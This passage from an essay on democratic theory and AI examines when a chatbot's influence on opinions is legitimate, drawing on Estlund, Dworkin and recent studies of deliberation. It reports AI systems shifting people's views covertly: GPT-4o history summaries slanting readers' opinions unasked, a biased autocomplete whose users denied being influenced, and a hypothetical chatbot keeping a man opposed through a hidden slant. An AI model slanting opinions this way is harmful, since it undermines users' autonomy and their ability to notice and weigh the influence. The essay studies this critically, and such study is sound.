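David Estlund raised a more general difficulty for proceduralism in *Democratic Authority* (2008). If fairness were all we wanted from a procedure, we could settle political questions by flipping a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. People who prefer discussion presumably expect it to produce better decisions, which requires some standard for judging decisions. Estlund does not conclude that the wisest should rule, because citizens can reasonably disagree about who they are. On this view, a deliberative poll would get its authority partly from being fair and partly from tending to get things right, so researchers would have to check both.

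Someone who puts autonomy first would care less about which opinion the man ended up with than about how he reached it. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires and values, and to accept or change them in light of that reflection. On this view, the man's new support for the payments would be acceptable if the chatbot gave him honest arguments and he thought them over, even though the poll went the other way. It would be wrong for the chatbot to keep him opposed through a hidden slant, even though his opinion would then match the poll.

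The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The word "deliberately" excludes much of the influence a model's defaults might have. GPT-4o's history summaries shifted readers' opinions although no one had asked for a slant, and readers had no better chance of noticing the slant than if someone had requested it.

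Researchers have tried to apply this kind of standard to real conversations. The guidelines in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguish users who take on values that are not their own from users who show "genuine moral learning", meaning that they reflect on the AI's perspective and feel that the new view authentically represents their values. Under these guidelines, the man could change his mind without counting as a victim. But people can feel that an opinion is their own when it is not, and most people who wrote with the biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them. Dworkin's account would also require that the influence had not damaged the man's ability to reflect. A stricter test would be to show him the arguments the chatbot left out and check whether he still supported the payments.

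Researchers can also score the quality of a discussion directly, without deciding which way opinions should move. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first reflected on the issue with a chatbot instructed to structure their thinking without steering it. Their groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a quality index than those of groups that had not reflected beforehand, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members had reflected alone. The improvement may have come from better justified arguments, more effort to find consensus and more respect for counterarguments. A proceduralist could accept these as signs of good influence whatever the groups concluded, but a realist would still want to know whether the groups had reached the right answer.
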